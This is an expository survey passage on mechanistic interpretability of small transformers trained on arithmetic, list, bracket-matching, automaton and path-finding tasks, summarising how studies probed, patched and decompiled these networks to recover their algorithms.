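Bai and colleagues compared the successful network with the ordinary one by changing one input digit at a time. In the successful network, each digit of the product responded to all the input digits it depends on, whereas in the ordinary network some of these effects were missing for the middle digits. A linear probe also recovered the running total much more accurately from the successful network.

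Its attention patterns suggest how it gathers the products. Call the digits of the two numbers a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, and the digits of the answer c₀ to c₇, all starting from the units. The hundreds digit, c₂, needs the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry from the lower columns. First-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store information about them at earlier positions:

| Position | Pairs stored there |
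|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ |

Just before the network writes c₂, second-layer heads attend to these positions and retrieve the information needed to compute it. It is unclear how the network routes a₀b₀, which matters least for c₂.

Bai and colleagues describe this as storing partial products, but an attention head that reads two digits can only produce a weighted average of their vectors. This average identifies the two digits but is not their product. The MLP presumably multiplies them, but Bai and colleagues do not explain how, and they call their analysis partial.

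The network represents digits with waves, much as networks do in modular addition. Bai and colleagues fitted six functions of the digit: a constant, a cosine and sine that repeat every ten digits, a cosine and sine that repeat every five, and a term that alternates between even and odd. These explained a median of 84% of the variance in the embeddings and 99% in the final layer. Six such functions would explain about 56% of the variance even in ten random numbers, so the fit to the final layer is much more impressive than the fit to the embeddings. In three dimensions, the final layer's digits form a pentagonal prism, with 0, 4, 8, 2 and 6 around one end and the odd digits around the other, each directly across from the even digit that differs from it by 5.

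### Repairing the failure

Bai and colleagues next tried to teach an ordinary network the missing step. They attached a linear output to each of two second-layer heads, trained these outputs to predict the running total for every answer digit, and added the prediction error to the usual loss. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without seeing written working. It developed similar attention patterns, along with a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. This method requires knowing which intermediate value the task needs, so it is not a general solution.

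Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck because it doesn't find the long-range connections between digits. But Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, greatly improved accuracy by putting spaces between the digits. They trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million examples, with the leading digit first and no intermediate steps written out. One network trained without spaces reached 1% accuracy, while three trained with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78%. This shows that ordinary training can find much of the necessary structure, at least with more data than Bai and colleagues used and a selection of examples that includes more carries.

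Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the network a position with no digit to represent, where it can prepare the next digit. The spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

At the space before each answer digit, the network represents the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. To test whether the network uses this angle, Satariyan and colleagues patched activations between pairs of questions whose column products had the same or nearly the same sum but whose incoming carries were 5 and 10. For the thousands column, patching the activation at a single space after the fifth of six layers changed the answer digit to match the other carry in 84% of cases. For the next column to the left, this worked in only 15% of cases, apparently because the network first assembles that carry at a neighbouring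 space. Because the column sums were matched, the test does not distinguish whether the patched value is the carry or the running total.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that long-range connections come from writing numbers in a line and are not part of multiplication. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication uses only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for these steps from numbers of up to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair, including numbers of 4,096 bits. However, the grid already contains the partial products, and training supplied the correct next state at every step. A transformer given the same help learned the single steps but failed when it had to repeat them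 on larger numbers.

### Values that a network holds but does not pass on

The running total was easy to read in Bai and colleagues' successful network, but that does not prove the network uses it. Darade and Thorat's transformers, trained to extract the digit at position D of N in base B, show why this inference is risky. Probes could read the power Bᴰ and the quotient N/Bᴰ at the token for D, but the answer positions took only D itself from that token.

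Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would not have prevented the mistake. Training clearly made the power easier to read from that token, closing 98% of the gap between the untrained probe score and a perfect one, but the answer positions did not take the power from there. Darade and Thorat suggest that, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, a calculation that is useful at the answer positions may also happen elsewhere without affecting the output.

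Darade and Thorat also searched for the attention connections the networks need. Accuracy was still 93.4% with about 20% of the candidate connections left. The inputs N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 routes the researchers found appeared in all three networks. The inputs therefore seem to combine late, at the answer positions, through a calculation the researchers did not work out.

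For multiplication, the probe shows that the running total is present in the successful network, and the added training signal shows that learning to predict this total helps another network. Neither result establishes that the successful network uses the total to calculate its answer. Patching by Satariyan and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a network can use a carry or running total, but this evidence applies to the networks they studied, and the patching works much better for some columns than for others.

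## Copying, sorting, counting and bracket matching

Researchers analyzed the addition and multiplication networks by hand, one head or probe at a time. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues automated most of this work for simpler tasks on lists and strings. Their method takes a transformer trained in the ordinary way and tries to produce a short program that behaves the same, the reverse of what Tracr does. They tested it on small transformers with GPT-2's architecture, each trained from scratch on a single task.

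### From a trained network to a program

The programs are in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that is closer to how trained transformers compute. Its select operation scores each pair of positions, and its aggregate operation turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, whereas RASP weights all selected positions equally. The two starting variables, the token and the position, are one-hot vectors, and an additional operation, project, turns variables into logits.

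The method first rewrites the whole network as a program. Because the token and position embeddings are added, the score a first-layer head gives to a pair of positions is the sum of four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part becomes a line of the program. The method repeats this for later layers, using all the variables that earlier layers produced, until every path through the network has its own variable. Most of these variables are lists with one entry per token or per position, so a person can read them.

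Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation, so the parts of a sum can't be handled separately. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with a constant. The rewriting is exact only if this substitution leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

The full program is usually far too long to read. For a network with one layer and four heads, it has 56 lines: 16 selects, 8 aggregates, 10 elementwise operations, 20 projections, a bias and the final prediction. Each additional layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because the four heads each make a new version of every variable and the MLP then doubles the total. The last layer of a four-layer network therefore starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its four heads compares every variable with every other. These comparisons take up 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

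The next step, causal pruning, gives every connection a trainable gate. Closing a gate replaces what passed through the connection with a learned constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then expand only what remains. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program to the same three lines.

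Finally, where possible, the method replaces the remaining matrices and MLP functions with simple primitives, such as "the same token", "the previous position" or "set the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0". This worked for only 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the others from tables of learned weights or from sample inputs and outputs.

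Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. A match means giving the same answer as the network, even when that answer is wrong. Replacing matrices with primitives lowered the match rate to 80% and 86% for two networks, but on both tasks another network yielded a program that stayed above 90%.

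### Finding the most frequent letter

Leaving out the handling of special markers, the three-line program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means the head attends equally to all positions, so a1 holds each token's share of the input. If the input is abbcb with a marker at each end, the share is 3/7 for b and 1/7 each for a and c. The second line uses the shares as logits, so the program outputs b.

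Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on this task with different random seeds, and all ten gave the same program. After pruning, the networks still had seven different sets of connections among them. The program is the same because it does not specify which head performs the computation.

### Copying

In the copying task, the network reads a list of distinct numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, and repeats it after a separator. In the first step of the extracted program, every position attends to the previous one and stores the number there.

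| Number at this position | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by the first step | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 |

When the network has just written 23, a second head attends to the position that has stored 23. That position contains 6, so the network writes 6. A special rule at the separator selects the first number, and a constant bias makes the network write the end marker when there is nothing left to copy. This two-step mechanism is called an induction head, and Friedman and colleagues' restricted network also learned it. Here the extraction replaced every operation with a primitive.

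The mechanism works only if the numbers are distinct. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would have stored it, and the second head could not select the right one. On lists where single numbers may repeat but pairs of neighbours may not, the network compares two numbers at once. Suppose it is copying 1, 2, 3, 1, 4 and has just written 3, 1. Both 2 and 4 follow a 1, but only 4 follows the pair 3, 1.

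Huang and colleagues extracted two programs for this task from the same training run. At step 3,300, the network made the two comparisons separately in attention and added their scores, so the position matching both scored highest. Later in training, its MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable before the comparison. Both versions were accurate, so the change in mechanism had little visible effect on performance.

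### Sorting

The sorting program handles the list 10, 15, 4, 9 one number at a time. Its attention scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one and decrease as the numbers get larger.

| Latest token | Number with most attention | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 4, the smallest | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | None stands out | End marker |

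Some attention also goes to other numbers, so the MLP picks out the one with the largest share. After 15, no larger number remains and attention is spread out, which causes the MLP to promote the end marker.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer sorting transformer with no MLP that uses the same attention pattern McDougall found in 2023. Unlike Lindner and colleagues' compiled sorting program, this sorting method never calculates a number's final position, and it is much easier to follow than Friedman and colleagues' learned program.

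But a short program can still be complex. The sorting program has five lines, one of which contains a table of learned scores for roughly 150 × 150 pairs of numbers that the extraction could not replace with a primitive. The MLP operation is also a learned function, which Huang and colleagues interpreted from sample inputs. The final program agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, just enough to count as a success.

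### Counting

In the counting task, the input gives the first and last numbers, such as 12 and 16, and the network writes 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. Most of this computation doesn't require attention. The network has learned a table that maps each number to its successor, and it looks up the number it has just written.

Attention determines where the count starts and ends. In a one-layer network, the separator attends to the smaller of the two given numbers, which sets the starting point. Each number after that attends to a larger number in the input. At 16, the input contains no larger number, and the network writes the end marker. A two-layer network used the same successor table but a more complicated stopping mechanism.

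Each number has its own entry in the table, so the network can count through familiar numbers but has no rule for producing new ones. It can still write longer runs than it saw in training. Only one of ten networks trained with the same settings generalised to longer runs, and it was the only one from which Huang and colleagues could extract a program. Of the eight tasks on which at least one network handled longer inputs, counting was the least reliable, apart from a task that involves three interleaved strings.

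### Short programs and longer inputs

Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data. Transformers achieve it on some tasks but fail on others that look no harder. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers are likely to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task at every length.

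The conjecture fits Zhou and colleagues' results, which *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on counting, finding the most frequent item, copying distinct tokens and sorting. They did not generalise on addition, parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) or copying with repeated tokens, tasks for which nobody knew a RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to improve performance on parity and addition, and reported the first strong length generalisation on these tasks for transformers trained from scratch.

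The existence of a short program does not by itself explain why training would find it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that large transformers with random starting weights mix many computations chaotically, and that a short RASP program should not be expected to make a task easy to learn. Even if a network generalises, it could be using another method. Huang and colleagues were able to look for the programs inside the networks. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted a network as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

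Besides the algorithmic tasks, the study used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "any number of a's, then any number of b's". For each language, the network had to output every symbol that could come next in a string. The table covers the network that generalised best on each task.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs? | Tasks | Programs extracted |
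|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

Some of the failures are weak evidence about generalizing to longer inputs, because the networks had not learned the task at any length. The best addition network got only half its answers right on lengths it had trained on. Comparing networks on the same task is more informative. Two networks trained to copy distinct tokens were both perfect on the training lengths. The two-layer network was 99.1% accurate on the longest inputs and yielded the program described above. The four-layer network got every one of the longest inputs wrong and yielded no program.

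Across random seeds, generalising is less closely tied to yielding a program. On lists with distinct pairs, all ten networks generalised but only seven yielded programs. On a task that requires finding the more frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings, two yielded programs and none generalised.

Networks that fail on long inputs may also be hard to convert into programs because their errors are erratic and the program has to reproduce them. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and required each program to match its network only on the training lengths. Three of the networks could then be converted, so a simple program can describe an accurate network on short inputs but not on longer ones. The other three still could not be converted, although almost all their answers at the training lengths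 were correct.

The five formal languages without programs raise a different problem. The networks generalised, but they depended on layer normalisation that no constant could replace. One of these languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. It has no program in C-RASP, a counting-based dialect used in later work on the conjecture, yet the network was perfect at every length tested. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy.

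The results strengthen the conjecture by showing that many networks that generalise run short programs. The copying program is the one that earlier work had proposed. But the results show a correlation across networks, and don't establish that having a short program caused them to generalise.

### Brackets of one type

A Dyck language is the set of strings in which all brackets are correctly matched. With two types of brackets, [()] belongs to the language and ([)] does not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Researchers often limit this depth because natural language rarely nests very deeply.

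The usual way to check brackets is with a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type. If there is only one type, only the stack's height matters, so counting is enough.

Huang and colleagues extracted such a counting rule from a network trained on one type of bracket with a maximum depth of four, writing a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. As in the program for the most frequent letter, a head attends equally to everything so far. Its output gives the shares of a, b and the start marker. The MLP then applies three rules:

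- a may come next if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of the start marker.
- b may come next if the share of a is greater than the share of b.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The start marker is needed because attention produces proportions, while the depth limit is a count of brackets. Each sequence has exactly one start marker, so its proportion equals the contribution of a single token at the current length.

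| String so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start marker | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aab | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | a or b |
| aaaa | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | b |
| aabb | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | a or end |

After aaaa, the difference is 4/5, which equals four times 1/5, so the program does not allow another a. In longer strings, each bracket changes the shares by less, so the MLP has to distinguish smaller differences. The network was 100% accurate on lengths up to 100 and 98.3% accurate on lengths of 101 to 150.

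### Several types of bracket

With several types of bracket, a network also needs to know which type to close. After `([]`, the next closing bracket must be `)`, because the last unmatched opening bracket is `(`. The total number of brackets isn't enough to determine this.

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that transformers can process languages of nested brackets if the nesting depth is limited. One construction recognises whether a string belongs to a language with maximum depth D, using D + 1 layers in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position. Another generates valid strings using two layers of ordinary attention. In such constructions, attention can imitate a stack. Once the first layer has computed each bracket's depth, a head in the second can attend to the last unmatched opening bracket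 and retrieve its type.

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, examined the attention patterns of trained networks and found them compatible with a stack. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that stack-like attention is neither necessary nor typical.

A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer transformer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. The second layer's attention then adds up contributions from all the brackets. If the contributions of each matched pair cancel, only those of the unmatched opening brackets remain. For ([]{, [ and ] cancel, leaving ( at depth 1 and { at depth 2. These are the contents of the stack, and an MLP can find the deepest one.

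This works even when attention is equal everywhere, as long as the vectors for matching brackets are opposite, so no head has to attend to the last unmatched bracket. If a head attends twice as strongly to closing brackets, the vectors it reads from them can be half as long and the pair still cancels. The attention pattern can therefore vary widely without changing the output.

Wen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, this cancellation is also necessary for optimal predictions at every length. If a matched pair left a small remainder, repeating the pair enough times would make the remainders outweigh everything else. Because layer normalisation keeps the total at a fixed size, the information about the last unmatched bracket would then shrink. The proof that cancellation is sufficient uses a six-layer MLP, which is larger than the one in an ordinary transformer layer.

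These alternatives also occur in practice. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with two types of brackets, a maximum depth of four and a length under 28. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but most of their second-layer attention patterns did not resemble a stack. Wen and colleagues compared the patterns from 40 random initializations on the same string. The average squared distance between two patterns was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 between random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to output only a particular encoding of each bracket's type and depth, the distance fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from differences in the first layer's output.

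Many of these networks did poorly on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and those whose matched pairs cancelled less well tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then penalised networks during training when putting matched brackets in front of a string changed their predictions for it. Cancellation and accuracy on long strings both improved. Because the experiment changed the training, it is better evidence about what causes length generalisation than a comparison between finished networks.

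### What a whole program can settle

Wen and colleagues conclude that inspecting a single attention head or weight matrix in isolation can mislead. They prove that, for any two smaller transformers, a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can very probably be pruned to approximate either one. The two pruned versions can share any one chosen weight matrix exactly, even if they compute different functions, so inspecting that matrix alone can't determine which function the network computes. The proof shows that such sharing is possible in pruned random networks, but not that it is common in trained networks. Wen and colleagues add that their results do not contradict work that analyses whole circuits.

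Extracting a program avoids part of the problem because it keeps the attention pattern together with what the rest of the network does with it. The program for the depth-four network shows that the MLP turns equal attention into a count, whereas the attention pattern alone reveals nothing about brackets. In a network with a maximum depth of two, the head gives a and b different weights, like the unbalanced patterns Wen and colleagues describe. Its extracted program has nine lines, and the additional lines combine the distorted counts with the current token and a bias. The program makes the same predictions as the network, which was perfect up to length 150.

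Several algorithms can solve the same task, but each extracted program describes only one network, a limitation that extraction methods have not yet overcome. Bracket matching alone yielded three variants of the counting method, at depths of two, four and twelve. The results do seem stable for a given network. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning with different settings on 21 networks. In 17 of them, every sufficiently accurate run kept a set of connections that either contained the published set or was contained in it.

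All of the bracket languages that Huang and colleagues used have a single type of bracket, so counting is enough to match them. The harder case, in which a network must remember which type to close, as Wen and colleagues' networks had to, remains untested. The method failed on the network with a maximum depth of three because its layer normalisation could not be replaced with a constant, although that network made no errors at any length tested.

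## State tracking and path finding

People usually follow a long series of swaps, or look for a route through a maze, one step at a time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't give every step of a long problem its own layer. It can still solve such problems by working on many parts at once, or by writing out intermediate results and reading them back.

### Repeated doubling

Composition of permutations is associative, so neighbouring permutations can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. For example, eight permutations of three objects can be combined this way, with the leftmost acting first. As before, the digits give the new positions of objects 1, 2 and 3.

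| Stage | Permutations |
|---|---|
| Input | 213, 132, 231, 321, 213, 321, 312, 132 |
| After round 1 | 312, 213, 231, 213 |
| After round 2 | 321, 132 |
| After round 3 | 231 |

Each round composes all neighbouring pairs at the same time. Working from left to right gives the same answer, 231, but takes seven compositions in a row. The number of permutations each result covers doubles with each round, so seven rounds are enough for 100 permutations.

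Paths can be merged in the same way. If B can be reached from A, and C from B, then C can be reached from A. Merging single edges gives paths of two edges, merging those gives paths of four, and a third merge gives paths of eight.

### Automata and their shortcuts

A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a rule δ that determines the next state from the current state and the next input:

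new state = δ(old state, input).

For example, a two-state automaton can track parity by changing state at every 1 and keeping the same state at every 0. In the permutation word problem, the inputs are permutations and the state is the composition of all inputs so far. A recurrent network can store the state and apply the transition function δ once per input. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a transformer with far fewer layers than inputs could produce the same states, which they call a shortcut solution.

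"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The construction treats each input symbol as a function from old states to new ones. These functions can be composed in pairs, and the results composed in pairs again, without knowing the automaton's current state. The method therefore works even for automata that lose information, such as one with a reset button.

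Many automata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't depend on the input's length. For parity, one layer is enough, because attention can count the 1s and the MLP can determine whether the count is odd. More complicated automata need several such counters, and sometimes memory units, arranged so that later ones can use the results of earlier ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, outline a two-counter solution for permutations of three objects.

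Each permutation of three objects can be written as a turn, followed by a swap of positions 2 and 3 if the permutation is odd. A turn of +1 moves every object forward one position, with position 3 wrapping around to position 1, and a turn of −1 moves every object back one position. Each swap reverses the direction of all later turns.

| Permutation | Turn | Swap? | Swaps before it | Corrected turn |
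|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | −1 | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| 132 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 231 | +1 | No | 2 | +1 |
| 321 | +1 | Yes | 2 | +1 |
| 213 | −1 | Yes | 3 | +1 |
| 321 | +1 | Yes | 4 | +1 |
| 312 | −1 | No | 5 | +1 |
| 132 | 0 | Yes | 5 | 0 |

The corrected turns add up to 4, which is 1 modulo 3, and the six swaps cancel. The result is a single turn of +1, or 231, as before. Both columns of counts are sums over earlier positions, which attention can compute in parallel. The number of layers is therefore the same for 8 permutations as for 800, although the MLP has to handle larger counts.

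This works because the parity of a product depends only on the parities of its factors. In A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, no label with fewer than 60 values has this property, except one that gives every element the same value. A5 is the smallest non-solvable group, meaning one that can't be broken down into counters. The full group, S5, is also non-solvable, because removing parity leaves A5.

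Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer with fixed depth and reasonable limits on its width and numerical precision can track such a group at every length, unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that count their inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow logarithmically but restricts each gate to two inputs. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

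To test whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including those for the groups A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The more complicated groups needed more layers. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as they continued.

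The networks had far fewer layers than inputs, so their high accuracy shows that they found some shortcut, but not which one. Liu and colleagues looked inside only a few networks. One tracked a position on a line with a wall at each end, where a move into a wall has no effect. Their construction for this task finds the most recent contact with a wall and adds up the moves since then. Some of the trained network's attention heads attended to the latest contacts with the left and right walls, as the construction requires.

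The shortcuts also generalised poorly. A network trained on parity with equal numbers of 0s and 1s became less accurate when the proportion changed, and it did badly on counts of 1s that had been rare in training. This would be expected if it counted the 1s and had memorised which counts are odd. Its accuracy fell on longer sequences too. A recurrent network remained perfectly accurate on both tests.

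### Two ways to track permutations

Li and colleagues examined more closely which algorithm language models learn for the permutation word problem. They trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. At every position, the model had to give the result of composing all the permutations so far. Most of their analysis used a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters that they fine-tuned on the task.

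They compared the models with four candidate algorithms. A sequential algorithm would compute one more state at each layer. A parallel one would find every state within a fixed number of layers, as the two counters do for three objects. In the associative algorithm, every position combines its partial result with an earlier position's at each layer. This doubles the number of permutations the result covers, so after l layers it covers the last 2ˡ. The parity-associative algorithm first computes parity with a parallel count, then uses the same doubling to find the rest of the answer.

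In the example above, six of the eight permutations are odd, so the result must be even, which leaves 123, 231 and 312. The second stage only has to determine which of these three is correct.

To distinguish the algorithms, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the model on the result. They then restored the original activations at the first few positions of one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. Suppose a model uses the associative algorithm on eight permutations. After one round, the final answer depends on partial results at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. Only the one at position 2 includes the first permutation, so restoring the first two positions is enough to recover the original answer. After two rounds, the first four positions have to be restored, and after three rounds, all eight.

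| Algorithm | Positions to restore | Positions where a probe finds the state | Positions where a probe finds parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more per layer | One more per layer | One more per layer, if readable |
| Parallel | All, after a fixed number of layers | All, after a fixed number of layers | All, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Doubles per layer | Doubles per layer | Doubles per layer, if readable |
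| Parity-associative | Doubles per layer, but all for parity | Doubles per layer | All, after a few layers |

The trained models fell into two groups, matching the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Patching and probing always placed a model in the same group. In the parity-associative models, restoring an intermediate number of positions gave answers that were wrong specifically in parity, because the altered parity had already reached the last position. These models also had heads in early layers that attended to odd permutations. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the associative models, whose later attention patterns formed a sparse tree.

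They found no evidence of the sequential or fully parallel algorithm, even for three objects, where a parallel solution exists. But the signatures are necessary conditions, so a different algorithm that combines permutations in the same order could produce them too. The signatures also concern only which permutations a layer has combined. The trace and coset accounts address how smaller networks compose two permutations.

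Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Their accuracy on parity and on the full state dropped at the same length, whereas in parity-associative models accuracy on the full state dropped at a shorter length than accuracy on parity, so the second stage was the weak point. Li and colleagues suspect that this stage depends on memorisation or rules of thumb.

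Two runs that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm after pretraining and the parity-associative one when trained from scratch. Model size made little difference. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified models by their accuracy at different sequence lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full patching and probing analysis.

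Earlier training can also influence which algorithm a model learns. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, including a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models trained from scratch always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with recurring topics. Training on documents of random symbols had no such effect, so the additional training alone does not explain the change.

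### Automata with written states

A transformer can avoid the depth limit by writing each state as a token and reading that token to compute the next state. Each step then composes the previous state with the next input just once. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with others on three groups of 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, A5, and a solvable non-commutative group.

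The transformer that wrote out its states learned all three groups, on sequences up to 100 times as long as its number of layers. As the theory predicts, an ordinary transformer did not learn A5 at every length. It also failed on longer sequences from the solvable group, even though a fixed-depth solution exists for that group. Training can therefore fail to find a solution that the architecture allows.

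Zhang and colleagues also divided each group's elements into subsets, trained models on sequences that each drew from a single subset, and tested them on sequences that mixed subsets. The transformer that wrote out its states still gave correct answers. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did not, although it had been perfect on the usual sequences.

Patching activations between prompts that lead to different states identified the components responsible for state tracking. On A5, the most important were the first MLP, at the position of the current input, and the last few MLPs, at the position of the latest written state. The final MLP contributed 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit.

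The 60 inputs and 60 previous states form 3,600 combinations, and 60 of these lead to each new state. Many neurons in the late MLPs were active mainly for the combinations that lead to a single state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the final MLP to a state in this way, 79.6% in the second-to-last MLP and 38.7% in the third-to-last. About 15.5% of the neurons in the final MLP matched their 60 combinations perfectly.

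Zhang and colleagues conclude that the transformer contains an automaton. The neuron results do show that it treats different histories alike when they lead to the same state, as an automaton must. However, neurons near the output of any accurate network might respond to the upcoming answer. Sorting them by state does not explain how the earlier layers combine an input with the previous state.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

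In path finding, the network reads a list of edges, a starting point and a goal, and must write the path between them. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied this task on binary trees with 16 nodes, where the path runs from the root to a given leaf. Their transformer had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training.

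The network must choose a branch at the root, but the edges leading down don't show which branch contains the goal. Working upwards from the goal avoids this choice, because every node has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network works upwards internally before it writes each step.

Suppose the path is 3, 7, 1, 9, 4, with root 3 and goal 4. The first layer copies each edge's starting node to the position of its ending node, so in the edge from 9 to 4, the position of the 4 also contains the 9. It also copies the goal to the position where the network will write its next step. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the node reached so far and copies the node where that edge starts.

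| Layer | Node added at the writing position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 |

The parent of 7 is 3, the current node, so the network outputs 7. With six layers, it can climb at most five edges this way.

Probes support the first step, since they could identify an edge perfectly from activations at the position of its lower node after the first layer, but not before it. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only copies that node, the replacement should not matter. The network kept nearly all of its performance for goals up to five edges away. For more distant goals, this account still described the first four layers, but not the heads in the last two.

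For those goals, the network also runs partial searches at positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, such as commas, which it uses as working memory. These searches start from other nodes in the tree and climb at the same time. If the writing position holds the path from B through C to the goal, and another position holds the path from A through E to B, the network can join them at B and move up several levels at once.

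A probe recovered these partial paths after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 92.8%. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the activations at these positions with activations from another tree. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that. The model therefore uses the partial paths mainly when the direct climb is too short.

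The last two heads also use a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children themselves. They attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its parent node and lowers the score of its child node. For most nodes inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. But the heads ignore the edges from the current node to its children, so those children's scores aren't lowered, and any that have children end up with a higher score. This helps when the goal is far away, because the next node on the path can't be a leaf.

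The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves to the root, although training used shuffled lists. The input used a different token for the same node depending on whether it was at the upper or lower end of an edge, which made the edges easier to match.

### Merging paths in larger graphs

In graphs that are not trees, a vertex can have several incoming edges, so following edges backward from the goal no longer gives a single path. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next vertex on a path between them.

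In simple random graphs, the correct next vertex is usually clear after looking one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs in which the required look-ahead was evenly distributed and common shortcuts did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 vertices each, was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph they tested.

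They found that this network merges paths at many vertices at once. Each vertex's position stores a set of vertices that it can reach or that can reach it. At each layer, attention finds a vertex at the boundary of this set and adds that vertex's own set. For example, if vertex 1 can reach the vertices in its set, which includes 3, and vertex 3's set includes 5, then the layer can add 5 to vertex 1's set. The distance covered can double at every layer, whereas the climb in Brinkmann and colleagues' network adds one edge per layer.

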